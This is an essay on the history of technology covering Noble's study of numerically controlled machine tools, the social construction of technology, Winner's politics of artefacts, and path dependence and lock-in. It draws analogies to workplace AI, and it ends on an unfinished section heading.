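The US Air Force paid for numerical control because it wanted faster aircraft, whose wings and engine blades had complicated curves that were slow and expensive to machine. Parsons won a contract in 1949, and over the next ten years the military spent at least $62 million on developing the technology and transferring it to industry. Manufacturers were not eager at first, and by 1953 only one machine-tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, had invested its own money. In 1955 the technology's promoters got the Air Force to specify numerical control for the machine tools it was stockpiling, when the only complete example was in the MIT laboratory. The Air Force then committed to pay for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories, and for the contractors to learn to use them.

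Because cost hardly mattered to the Air Force, builders competed on performance and had no reason to make a cheap version. The Air Force also pushed the industry to adopt one programming language, APT, which could control movement along five axes but needed a large computer and highly trained programmers. Aircraft companies already had simpler languages of their own, and many of their staff resisted APT. Senior managers overruled them to win Air Force contracts, which covered a firm's costs and added a profit. Noble argues that adopting APT as the standard held back simpler languages for a decade, along with the small workshops that could not afford APT.

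Record-playback had no comparable patron. GE funded the project itself, and Holmes recalled that the money ran out before he could fix the faults customers complained about. Eric Leaver, a Canadian inventor who built a similar system in the same year, had started his company with $10,000. GE also sold its controls only to firms that built machine tools, so the workshops that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it. According to Holmes's boss, GE stopped promoting the system after accepting a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control equipment.

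### What the managers wanted

Money alone might explain the outcome, but Noble thinks managers also wanted numerical control because it promised them power over machinists. Machinists had long practised "pacing", holding down their output to protect piece rates, make work last or keep some time for themselves. In January 1946 a strike closed every GE plant in the country, and 15,000 union members turned out at Schenectady alone. GE's automation project began there later that year. Holmes said the engineers did not tell the union about it, and Parsons kept his own project from the union at his workshop.

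When GE demonstrated record-playback, an engineer from a leading machine-tool company told GE that he wanted a machine to do "what I say, not what I do". This was partly a technical point, since a recording can contain only what a machinist is able to do. Earl Troup, who worked on both systems at GE, said the other reason was that with record-playback the machinist still decided the speed of the machine and the number of cuts, and therefore how much the shop produced. Troup said numerical control moved those decisions to management, and asked "why shouldn't we have control over it?"

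A later episode at Ford is harder to blame on the Air Force. In 1972 Ralph Kuhn, a plant supervisor, used an inspection machine to trace models of ordinary car parts and record a control tape directly. He made the tape for a window regulator in ten minutes, while Ford's computer method could take days. His superiors ordered him to stop. Noble says that managers opposed the method because machinists could have used it without engineers. But he also reports that Ford's specialists had spent a great deal on the rival method and did not want to admit to an expensive mistake. Most of the story comes from Kuhn, who was still angry about it ten years later.

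Much of the GE evidence has the same weakness, because it consists of engineers' recollections from some thirty years later. Noble found that vital Air Force records no longer existed when he began his research. But the engineers had little reason to invent a motive that made their employer look bad, and several independently gave the same account. Studies from the period also support them. The sociologist Earl Lundgren examined seven workshops and factories in the late 1960s and found that all of them wanted to move as much planning as possible from the shop floor to the office.

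### What happened on the shop floor

Managers then discovered that they still needed machinists. Tools wore down, castings came in rough and programs contained mistakes, so an operator who only pressed buttons produced scrap. At a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania, a wrongly coded tape once moved the machine while its drill was still inside the metal. The two-pound drill flew fifty feet and knocked off a helper's hat. The operator, John Glavin, decided after this that he had to understand the tapes. "I'm going to know this thing, because this might kill me," he told his union's newspaper.

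Operators also continued to pace their own work. The machines had a dial for adjusting the programmed speed, and in many shops operators kept all the dials at 70 or 80 percent. Some managers responded by writing programs at 130 percent. Others locked the dials, but then operators could not make the corrections needed to produce good parts. Several firms eventually put skilled people on the machines and raised their pay, although some did so unofficially, apparently hoping that the machines would one day need less skill.

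Noble used these findings to correct Braverman, who had tended to assume that managers got what they intended. In Noble's view, power relations affect a production technology first when managers choose its design and again when workers and managers fight over its use. The outcome of that fight can differ from place to place even when the machines are the same.

His main example of this compares two factories in the late 1970s, the GE plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway. They had about the same number of employees, made similar products and used the same types of computer-controlled machine. At Lynn, GE did not let operators edit the programs and often locked the controls. If a program failed on a night shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, operators routinely changed the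 programs, and a programmer said he didn't mind because "the operator knows best".

The metalworkers' union at Kongsberg was unusually strong. In 1971 it had hired the government's computing centre to study the new technology without involving management. It later won the right to take part in decisions about new systems, and appointed a "data shop steward" to examine them. Noble admits that the factory was exceptional even in Norway. We cannot tell from two factories how much the union contributed compared with Norwegian law or the town's close-knit community. But Kongsberg alone is enough to disprove the claim that these machines require managers to keep operators away from the programs.

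### Could record-playback have worked?

Noble concluded that numerical control won because of who supported it, and that record-playback had been a workable alternative for most of industry. The Society for the History of Technology says his work had a "distinctly polarized reception". Some of the objections are technical, and he reports many of them himself. Record-playback copied any error in the original, and its motors added more during both recording and playback. The GE team had not yet found a reliable way to pause a recording or to play it back faster than the machinist had worked. A tape made with a sharp tool could also spoil the next part if the tool had worn down since.

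Noble accepts that record-playback could not make the Air Force's most complicated parts, which needed four or five axes. But he says a machinist could do more than 90 percent of metalworking by hand, and therefore record it. He points out that numerical control had serious problems too. One of the engineers who designed APT described years of "tremendous turmoil" in getting it to work, but numerical control, unlike record-playback, had Air Force funding during those years.

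Robots provide further evidence for Noble. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, worked by record-playback: a worker guided its arm through a task and the robot repeated it. General Motors bought one in 1961, so the technique was good enough to sell, though spraying paint requires less precision than cutting metal. Nobody properly marketed record-playback for machine tools, so no one can know what it would have cost or how many workshops would have bought it. Noble has shown that it worked in demonstrations and deserved a trial, but not that it would have succeeded.

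The importance of managers' desire for control is also uncertain. Noble says he stresses it because other accounts leave it out, and he lists other reasons for preferring numerical control, such as savings on the templates and fixtures that hold a part in place. If managers had valued control over workers so highly, more of them should have been willing to pay for it, but American firms mostly held back until the Air Force offered to pay. British managers also had trouble with their machinists. Yet according to Hamilton (1997), four British companies developed automatic controls for machine tools in the mid-1950s, the expected customers did not appear, and all the early projects failed. The desire for control may have helped decide which technology American managers preferred, but they seem to have needed public money before they acted on it.

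### Who programs the machines

Critics also questioned whether the factories he studied were typical. In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, two writers objected to the claim that numerical control takes away skill. B. Kuttner, who had a commercial interest in the matter because he ran a Michigan company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that big aerospace firms accounted for less than 10 percent of the machines in use. Most were in small workshops, where he saw workers' skills increase. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but thought it overstated how far automation must oppress workers.

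In 1986, the management researcher Maryellen Kelley looked at the question more systematically by re-examining case studies from several countries on how managers had organised work around programmable machines. She found no overriding pattern of deskilling and little sign of a general rise in skill. The results varied with the form of the technology, the country's system of industrial relations, the existing organisation of the workplace, and whether the machines caused unexpected trouble. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, Kelley (1990) then asked what distinguished workplaces that let blue-collar workers program the machines from those that did not.

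Her findings count against Braverman if he meant that employers will always separate planning from doing. They count less against Noble, who had already described Kongsberg and the failure of deskilling in American shops, but they weaken his contrast between the two technologies. If machinists could program numerically controlled machines wherever managers let them, the choice of numerical control in the 1950s did not permanently determine who would have power on the shop floor. It may have done so for some twenty years, until small computers made it practical to program at the machine.

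### How much room the managers had

These histories refute any account of automation in which nobody makes decisions. They name the Air Force officers, MIT engineers and GE managers who made them, and some of those people explained what they wanted. But Noble describes managers in one firm after another making the same choice. If GE had replaced Troup, his successor would probably have wanted the same machine. Noble attributes this pattern to the conflict between owners and workers under capitalism, so his explanation is structural even though it identifies the people who chose.

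Competition may limit managers' choices further. Braverman wrote that the drive for productivity is "enforced upon laggards" by the threat of competition. Later writers developed this idea into a full theory. Numerical control is a poor test of it, because the government protected the first firms to adopt the technology from the cost of a bad decision. Those firms had more freedom than most companies buying AI with their own money, so the fact that their managers could afford to indulge a preference for control doesn't show that managers with less money could do the same.

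Smaller firms had much less choice. Workshops that wanted military contracts had to use APT. The Buffalo Tool and Die Company, a supplier to Ford, bought a three-axis machine because Ford insisted. It then depended on Ford to make the tapes, and Ford served its own workshops first. The machine often stood idle and, according to Kuhn, whom Noble interviewed, the company went bankrupt. Buffalo's owners were under pressure, but it came from a customer that could have behaved differently. The hospital director who says there was no choice might be in a similar position, with an insurer or a ministry setting the terms.

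Some of Winner's claims are consistent with these histories. The Air Force asked for a language that could handle complicated aircraft parts, and small workshops lost access to automation for about ten years. Noble doesn't show that anyone wanted to exclude the workshops. Their exclusion followed from decisions that officials and contractors made for other reasons, which is what Winner meant by drift. The histories also support his view that people often adapt to a technology after the chance to shape it has passed, since firms that had paid for numerical control had little reason to go back. His claim that advanced technology requires hierarchy is less well supported. Kongsberg still had managers and specialist programmers, but it gave operators a power that American managers said operators could not have.

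### From machine tools to AI

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, has extended this tradition to AI. In a lecture on the history of automation, Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, revived an idea of the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. Babbage held that once people have divided a job into simple tasks, the division itself suggests how to build a machine that does them. He designed his calculating engine on the model of a French project that had split the making of mathematical tables among many human calculators. (*Monthly Review*, which published an essay called *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI*, also goes back to Babbage for the origins of the debate.)

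Pasquinelli argues that AI continues this process on a much larger scale. Its developers train models on the recorded work of huge numbers of people, some of whom earned small sums for repetitive online tasks. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform helped to build ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures on which researchers trained early image-recognition systems. The models can then do many similar small tasks. He calls machine learning "the automation of automation", because engineers no longer have to analyse a job before a machine can imitate it.

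On this description, AI resembles record-playback because it depends on recordings of skilled people at work. But record-playback gave machinists some bargaining power, because a machinist had to be there to record each new part. AI is closer to numerical control in that a model can produce work nobody recorded, and the company that owns it decides who may change it. The comparison suggests that record-playback would have protected machinists only until someone could get new parts out of old recordings.

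Pasquinelli says much less about motive than Noble did. He suggests that the AI revolution is "directed to neutralise" protest movements and new kinds of intellectual work, which implies that someone is directing it. But his evidence concerns how AI systems work and where the ideas behind them came from. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network in the 1950s, borrowed methods from psychological testing, but this does not explain why a hospital or a warehouse would use AI today. Employers might buy AI to watch or replace their staff, or because it is cheap or their competitors have it. Pasquinelli cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who hold that automation removes some jobs while lower costs and new tasks create others, so we could not infer what employers had intended even from the number of jobs lost.

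A historian making Noble's argument about AI would need the kind of evidence Noble collected on machine tools: what buyers asked for, which products they turned down, and whether they locked the controls. At the hospital, someone could check whether the director rejected a version that let nurses correct the software, and whether managers use its records to rank nurses by speed. The data shop steward at Kongsberg did much the same before each new system arrived, looking for any feature that could measure an individual's performance, and according to Noble, every new system had one.

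## Social constructivism and Winner's reply, 1984 to 1993

Noble explained the design of machine tools by a conflict between managers and workers that he believed ran through all of capitalism. Other researchers wanted a method that did not assume in advance whose conflicts mattered. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed one in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), borrowing much of it from the sociology of science.

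The sociologist David Bloor had argued that researchers should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. For example, physicists once reported a form of radiation called N-rays, which turned out not to exist. Under Bloor's principle, a sociologist cannot say that physicists believed in X-rays because X-rays are real, but believed in N-rays because they fooled themselves. The sociologist has to explain both beliefs by how people persuaded each other. Researchers who apply the principle to machines have to explain how people came to agree that a design worked, instead of saying that it won because it worked.

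Pinch and Bijker also denied that technology simply applies what science discovers. If it did, inventions would follow the order of discoveries, and law-like determinists would have a stronger case. The evidence was mixed. A US Defense Department study found that most technological growth came from engineering projects with a practical mission, while a study for the National Science Foundation traced most of it to basic research. Critics had found both studies insufficiently rigorous, and Pinch and Bijker concluded only that the view of technology as applied science was too simple.

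### The bicycle

Their best-known case is the bicycle. A common model in the 1870s was the high-wheeled Ordinary, now usually called the penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn, but the rider sat high up and could easily pitch over the handlebars.

A researcher using the method starts by identifying the relevant social groups. According to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, this means looking for people who talk about the artefact in the same way. For the Ordinary, these groups included bicycle makers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling.

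The Ordinary had interpretative flexibility because these groups disagreed about what it was. In Rosen's (1993) retelling in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, some people saw a "macho machine" and others a dangerous one. It worked for young men who enjoyed the risk, but not for people who wanted to travel safely. Riders who wanted speed had reason to prefer larger wheels, those who feared a fall had reason to prefer smaller ones, and makers tried both.

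The researcher then follows the dispute to closure, when it stops and the design settles. Klein and Kleinman (2002) explain in *The Social Construction of Technology* that design work continues until the artefact no longer poses a problem for any relevant group. Sometimes people merely declare the problem solved, for instance by advertising how safe the new model is. Sometimes they find that a design solves a different problem. The standard example is the air-filled tyre, summarised in UMSL's lecture notes *The Social Construction*. John Dunlop thought his tyre was the best cure for vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sport cyclists did not mind vibration. They accepted it when it proved to make bicycles faster. After 1898 people took it for granted that a bicycle had air tyres and a diamond-shaped frame. Something similar could happen at the hypothetical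 hospital if the nurses rejected the triage software as a judge of urgency but kept it because it wrote up their notes.

The case counts against the idea that bicycles improved along a single path toward greater efficiency. Cyclists in 1880 saw rival machines for rival purposes, although a museum display running from the Ordinary to the modern bicycle looks like a series of improvements. The air tyre later succeeded for a different reason from the one its inventor had in mind.

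Pinch and Bijker did not show that the bicycle could easily have turned out otherwise. We have only one history to examine, and most bicycles still have air tyres and something like a diamond frame, so makers might have ended up there by almost any route. Agreement alone did not settle the design either. Cyclists had to care about speed before a fast tyre could win them over, but negotiation could not have made a slow tyre win races. Pinch and Bijker also did not show that anybody controlled the outcome. Several groups pushed for what they wanted and ended up with a machine that none of them had planned, which is close to what Winner called drift.

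### Winner on the politics of artefacts

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) had already given his own account of how design and power are connected. He agreed that social and economic forces shape technology, and called this idea a needed antidote to naive determinism. But he thought scholars who stopped there were treating technical things as if they did not matter, and studying a machine no differently from a tax. He argued that artefacts could be political in two ways. People may settle a dispute by building something in a particular way, or a technology may require a certain kind of authority to run.

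The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a certain kind of authority, because it is so lethal that any government that owns one must keep it under a strict chain of command. Most cases are less clear. The business historian Alfred Chandler held that railways had required the first managerial hierarchies in American business, and Friedrich Engels had made a similar argument about cotton mills. Winner distinguished technologies that require a social arrangement from those that are only compatible with it, and left open which kind the railways were. A working counterexample can sometimes settle the question, as the Kongsberg factory did for computer-controlled machine tools.

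Winner used a story about bridges to show how people settle disputes by building. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park construction from the 1920s to the 1970s, built about two hundred low overpasses over Long Island's parkways. Some left only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too little for the twelve-foot buses. Winner followed Robert Caro's 1974 biography, which said that Moses chose the height on purpose, to keep out buses and make it harder for poor and black New Yorkers who relied on public transport to reach Jones Beach, his celebrated public park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

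### What became of the bridge story

The story became popular in STS, and scholars embellished it. One German article called Moses an architect and said Winner had discovered the bridges himself. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, went back to the source and found that Caro's claim rested on two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had inferred Moses's purpose after measuring a bridge with a yardstick. American parkways generally barred buses and trucks, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. People without cars could also reach Long Island by train, and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways.

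Later measurements partly supported the story. The historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found Moses's substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021). An article on HNN reports that four of the Southern State bridges had less than eight feet of clearance, compared with one on three Westchester parkways combined. But Campanella also observed that the early parkways excluded buses and trucks for aesthetic rather than racial reasons, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*.

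Caro recalled, in an interview excerpted in *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever* (2022), that Shapiro told him Moses's side had also got a law passed to keep buses off the parkways. Moses might have wanted low bridges as well, because a ban is easier to repeal than a bridge is to raise. Shapiro is still the only direct witness to the motive. The bridges are unusually low, and Moses may have meant them to exclude people, but nobody has shown that they kept anyone from the beach whom the bus ban would not have stopped anyway.

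Winner's general claim does not depend on the bridge example. He admitted that stories of deliberate exclusion sounded "almost conspiratorial" and gave other examples in which nobody meant any harm. Disabled Americans protested in the 1970s that they could not use ordinary buses, buildings and pavements, and Winner blamed this mostly on neglect. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester and bred a tougher, less tasty tomato that could survive it. The machine saved five to seven dollars a ton but cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could justify buying one. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who examined the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry.

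Winner also cited a case with a documented motive. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organised a union. Unskilled workers ran the machines and produced worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, once the union was gone. However, he attacked the union by buying the machines, and nothing in their design was anti-union.

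Joerges also objects more broadly that the shape of built things seldom controls anybody, and he thinks it matters more who has the right to use them. When the constructivists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied that the bridge story was an urban legend that nobody could ever settle, Joerges (1999) answered in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that his argument had never depended on Moses's intentions. His view fits the parkways, where a rule kept the buses off, but not a library with steps at the entrance, where a wheelchair user has the right to enter but can't get in. Joerges allows for exceptions but calls them trivial, although they aren't trivial for the people they exclude.

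### Strong and mild constructivism

Constructivists disagreed among themselves about whether technologies have effects of their own. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* (1997), the philosopher Philip Brey divided them into three camps. Strong constructivists, among whom he counts Pinch and Bijker, follow Bloor's principle strictly and attribute no powers or effects to technologies themselves. Mild constructivists hold that social groups shape a technology but that the technology has real effects, which vary with the setting. Actor-network theorists such as Bruno Latour describe networks in which devices and natural forces count as actors alongside people.

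The distinction matters for arguments about lost control. If everything about a technology comes from social choices, it is hard to see how it could have consequences that nobody chose, and Brey thinks strong constructivists struggle to explain them. Mild constructivists don't have this problem, and two of them reprinted Winner's article on artefacts as an example of their own approach. He was therefore closer to some constructivists than the later quarrel suggests.

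The strong version also has trouble accounting for traffic accidents. NYC Urbanism mentions a bus full of high school students that crashed into a low bridge on the Southern State Parkway. The bridge was too low for the bus, however historians interpret it. Strong constructivists may reply that their principle is a rule for doing research and does not deny that bridges are solid. If so, the principle gives them no grounds for rejecting a claim that a technology has effects.

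### Winner's objections and the replies

Winner attacked the constructivists in a 1991 address, which he published in 1993 as *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*. According to AcaWiki's summary, he praised their empirical care. A "black box" is a device whose workings people have stopped questioning, and Winner said the one the constructivists had opened was "a remarkably hollow one".

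Winner complained that constructivists explain how a technology came about and then lose interest, although most of the harm comes later. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* (Aibar, 1996) defended the constructivists, replying that effects do matter but that researchers should not treat a technology and its effects as two separate things. Aibar argued that values enter a design from the start, so a government that waits to soften the effects acts too late. He favoured forms of technology assessment that try to influence engineers while they are still designing. Brey adds that leaving out consequences makes the constructivists' work narrow but not wrong.

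Bijker later defined social impact as a change in a group's "technological frame" after a design has settled. The frame is the knowledge, goals and habits through which the group understands a technology. When fluorescent lamps came in, the groups involved had to adopt new theories and practices. Bijker's definition leaves out a lot if it is used to define harm. A patient who waits an extra hour because of triage software has suffered an effect of it, whether or not any group changes its ideas.

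Winner also thought the method would miss people who were never heard. Researchers using it identify groups by what their members say about an artefact, and people whom designers ignore may have had no occasion to say anything. Some of California's farmworkers eventually sued the university, but by then the harvesters were already in the fields. Aibar answers that constructivists know groups have unequal power and that closure is usually not a democratic agreement. They also have tools for finding issues that were never raised for discussion, such as the "script" of an artefact, meaning the assumptions about its users that designers build into it. Triage software that accepts symptoms only in English has a script in which every patient speaks English. Researchers can use a script to find out who is missing, but only if they think to look, and the definition of a relevant social group doesn't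 lead them to do so.

Another complaint was that constructivists describe each group's view without saying who is right. Winner considered this neutrality a political stance because it leaves existing injustices undisturbed. Aibar says that this relativism applies only to method, so a researcher who won't explain a design's success by its efficiency may still think the design unjust. Aibar also thinks that the weaker groups in these disputes already know what they want, and that they need practical resources more than moral advice from philosophers. Bijker hoped that showing people that "things could have been otherwise" would encourage them to demand a say. Brey finds no convincing evidence that this has happened, and cites examples of powerful groups using constructivist studies for their own ends. Aibar admits that his colleagues had paid too little attention to politics.

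Winner's remaining objection was that constructivists overlook deeper patterns in technological change. He argued that they explain a design by what various groups wanted, but seldom ask why those groups existed or wanted such things, or whether technology has some dynamic of its own. Brey regards this as the only one of the four objections that challenges the constructivists' explanations and not just their choice of topics. Rosen, who largely worked within the method, similarly complained that its last step, which should connect the design to the wider society, was underdeveloped. Klein and Kleinman later tried to add social structure to the method.

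The constructivists answered by looking for power and culture in the frames of particular groups. Bijker also conceded that a settled artefact can become "obdurate". Once people have invested enough in it, its meaning is hard to change, and it may then seem to determine what society does next. Aibar insists that people can reopen any black box "provided that enough work is done". He concedes a lot with that condition, since a determinist could accept it and add that the work is usually more than anyone will do. Aibar is more convincing when he answers Winner's remark that determinism was a straw man. He says that few academics defended determinism, but officials still used it to justify leaving decisions to experts.

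### Patterns too large for a case study

Researchers who study one technology closely find choices almost everywhere. Pinch and Bijker followed the bicycle over a few decades, a period short enough for individual makers, riders and advertisements to matter. Over 150 years, people in rich countries went from horses to bicycles and cars, and travelled faster and further. Nobody could discover or rule out that longer trend by studying the air tyre.

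The same thing happens with businesses. Someone who investigates a failed restaurant may find a bad lease and a quarrel between the owners, and correctly conclude that it need not have closed. Yet the share of restaurants that close each year might hardly change from decade to decade, because rents and competition affect them all.

More case studies would not necessarily help. Brey says the approach had already produced dozens of books and hundreds of articles, but its method explains technical change through controversies, which directs researchers towards technologies that people fought over. Those cases are bound to show a lot of choice. Technologies that every competitor adopted with little argument would be the determinists' best evidence, but they are less likely to be studied.

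A long-run pattern is therefore compatible with everything Pinch and Bijker found, and Dafoe later argued that each side may be right at its own scale. But this compatibility is not evidence that such a pattern exists. Anyone who claims one needs to show that it held across many societies, including some that tried to refuse a technology, and explain what sustained it.

Such claims also depend on detailed histories, which can be wrong, as the story of the bridges was. Japan's suppression of firearms, which Hanks and Hanks discussed, may be another example. Joerges cites Conrad Totman's review of Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun*, a well-known book on the episode. According to Joerges, Totman wrote that Japan's rulers had not intended to go back to swords and that the country had not done so. If that is right, the episode is not evidence that a society can give up a powerful weapon, or that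 it will eventually have to take it up again.

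## Path dependence and lock-in as a loss of control without determinism, 1985 onward

Constructivists accepted that a settled design is hard to change, but they said little about how that difficulty builds up. Economists and historians took up the question in the 1980s. They use "path dependence" to mean that later outcomes depend on early, sometimes accidental, events. Lock-in is a state in which no one acting alone will bear the cost of leaving an established technology. If this account is right, people can end up stuck with a technology they could easily have refused at the start.

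### Cheap to change early, hard to change late

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people could change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from unmade roads. Road builders could deal with the dust, but nobody could have predicted the car's later effects with enough confidence to justify restricting it.

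Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem, so he advised governments to prefer technologies that would be easy to modify or abandon if they turned out to be a mistake. But people can often foresee some of a technology's effects early on. Someone at the hypothetical hospital could have guessed that nurses who never sort patients unaided would not learn how, just as city planners in Winner's example could have predicted the noise.

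Thomas Hughes, an American historian of electric power, used the term "technological momentum" for a position between determinism and social constructivism, which he explained in a chapter of the same 1994 collection as Bimber's. As a technical system grows and ages, society influences it less and it influences society more. Momentum comes from workers' skills, special-purpose equipment, and organisations whose staff have careers to protect.

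Hughes had earlier studied the German chemical company BASF. During the First World War it built huge high-pressure plants to make nitrogen compounds for explosives. After the war it needed new work for its engineers, so it turned their expertise to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. The petrol cost far more than imports. In 1933 the company, by then part of the IG Farben combine, accepted a price guarantee from Hitler's government. Hughes thought the project's momentum helped draw the firm into cooperating with the Nazis, but he did not say it left the directors no choice. He also thought momentum could be broken, as when the oil shock of the 1970s forced American carmakers to rethink their large cars.

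### The typewriter keyboard

Hughes described momentum but gave no way to calculate a technology's momentum. Economists offered a more exact mechanism, and their best-known example is the keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why the top row of letters on a computer begins with QWERTY when nothing about computers requires it.

The QWERTY layout comes from a typewriter that Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, began building in the 1860s. Its type bars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and she could not see the resulting errors until she lifted the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. Mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that took over production in 1873, moved the R into the top row, which let salesmen impress customers by typing TYPE WRITER using only that row.

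At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and the layout's position was weak. Rival designs eliminated type bars and the jams they caused. Some of these had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Then touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its inventors had developed it on Remington's QWERTY layout. As offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn the layout, and the growing number of trained typists gave other offices more reason to buy the machines.

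Typists could not easily learn a new layout, but manufacturers could rearrange their keys at little cost, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as an option. David named three conditions for lock-in: parts of a system that have to match, costs that fall as more people use the same system, and investments, such as a typist's training, that people cannot easily undo. He described people in the keyboard market as free to choose but "held fast in the grip of events long forgotten".

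David also claimed that QWERTY was the wrong standard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to the Navy, typists who switched to it repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work.

### Arthur's model, with numbers

Arthur's working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983, revised for publication in 1989) gave the idea a mathematical form. In the model, two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Each buyer chooses one when their old equipment wears out, and then keeps it. Both technologies improve with use. Half the buyers (type R) initially prefer technology A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Nobody knows in what order the buyers will arrive.

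Suppose the buyers are hospitals choosing triage software. Product A gives the nurse a finished urgency score, while product B prompts her with questions and lets her set the score. Type R hospitals are short of experienced nurses and prefer A, while type S hospitals have plenty and prefer B. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of hospitals that have already adopted A and B. A type R hospital gets 10 + *a* from A and 8 + 1.5*b* from B. A type S hospital gets 8 + *a* from A and 10 + 1.5*b* from B.

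In Arthur's own model with two types of buyer, both technologies improve at the same rate. With these numbers, B improves faster, so the market can settle on the worse product. Arthur examined unequal rates of improvement separately, in a model with one type of buyer.

| Earlier adopters | Type R from A | Type R from B | Type S from A | Type S from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
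| 1 of A | 11 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 of A | 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 of A | 13 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 of A | 110 | 8 | 108 | 10 |
| 100 of B | 10 | 158 | 8 | 160 |

If the first three hospitals are all type R, they all pick A. The fourth then does better with A whatever its type, and its choice makes A more attractive to the fifth, so every later hospital also picks A. The chance of three type R hospitals in a row is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 8. Other sequences also end with A. If hospitals facing a tie follow their original preference, A takes the whole market about 29 percent of the time, and B the rest.

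After 100 hospitals have adopted A, it is worth 110 or 108 to the next hospital, depending on that hospital's type. If those 100 had chosen B, B would be worth 158 or 160. So although every director chose the better product available at the time, even a type R hospital arriving at that point would prefer that the others had chosen B.

The numbers also illustrate Collingridge's dilemma. After three adoptions of A, a health ministry could persuade the next type S hospital to choose B with a subsidy of just over 1. After 100 adoptions, it would have to pay a type S hospital just over 98 and a type R hospital just over 102. But after three adoptions nobody has used B, so nobody has seen how fast it improves. This is in one respect worse than the situation Collingridge described, because he expected people to discover a technology's harms eventually, but if no hospital ever uses B, they may never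 discover what they missed.

Arthur's argument is incompatible with law-like determinism, because someone who knew every hospital's preferences and the full table of payoffs still could not predict which technology would win. He accepted that an observer with complete knowledge of the world could, but that observer would need to know the order in which the hospitals' old equipment wore out. The cause is therefore an accident of timing, whereas Bimber's strict definition requires it to be technology itself.

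Not every technology becomes locked in. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites, so rival sources of electricity can share the market. Arthur also noted that two technologies may coexist if their improvements level off. Anyone who claims that a technology is subject to lock-in must therefore show that its advantages keep growing with use, at least until its rivals have gone.

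### Railway gauge

A model shows only that lock-in is possible. The width of railway track, or gauge, provides better historical evidence because different regions began with different gauges. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces the most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Stephenson kept this gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, though his rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The railway opened in 1830 and became a model for builders in other countries.

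More than half the world's railway routes now have Stephenson's gauge, although most engineers have preferred something wider. The gauge has outlasted all the original track and rolling stock because railways replace worn track and worn wheels at different times, and each new part has to fit the old ones. A new line also benefits from having the same gauge as its neighbours, even if its engineers would have chosen another.

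We have only one history of the bicycle, but we can compare several histories of railway gauge. Where the first builders chose a different width, later builders usually copied it. Spain still uses its own gauge on most of its network, deterred by an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion. Wherever a region has settled differences between gauges, it has chosen one of the earliest. This is good evidence that early choices persisted for reasons other than merit.

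The history of railway gauge is weaker evidence that lock-in does great harm. Engineers who would now choose a broader gauge do not think the benefit would justify conversion. Mixed gauges cause more trouble, since passengers and freight may have to change trains. But North America, which had six gauges in widespread use by the 1870s, standardised quickly once traffic between regions grew and the railway companies cooperated. A single company could hardly have done this alone.

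Nuclear power is a higher-stakes but less certain case. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) argued that the light-water reactor came to dominate largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily, although people considered other designs better. Engineers had adapted it from submarines, and governments hurried it into civilian use for political reasons during the Cold War. As with Noble's machine tools, military money gave one design a head start. Nobody developed the alternatives as much, so the claim that they would have been better rests on engineering judgement.

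### The reply from Liebowitz and Margolis

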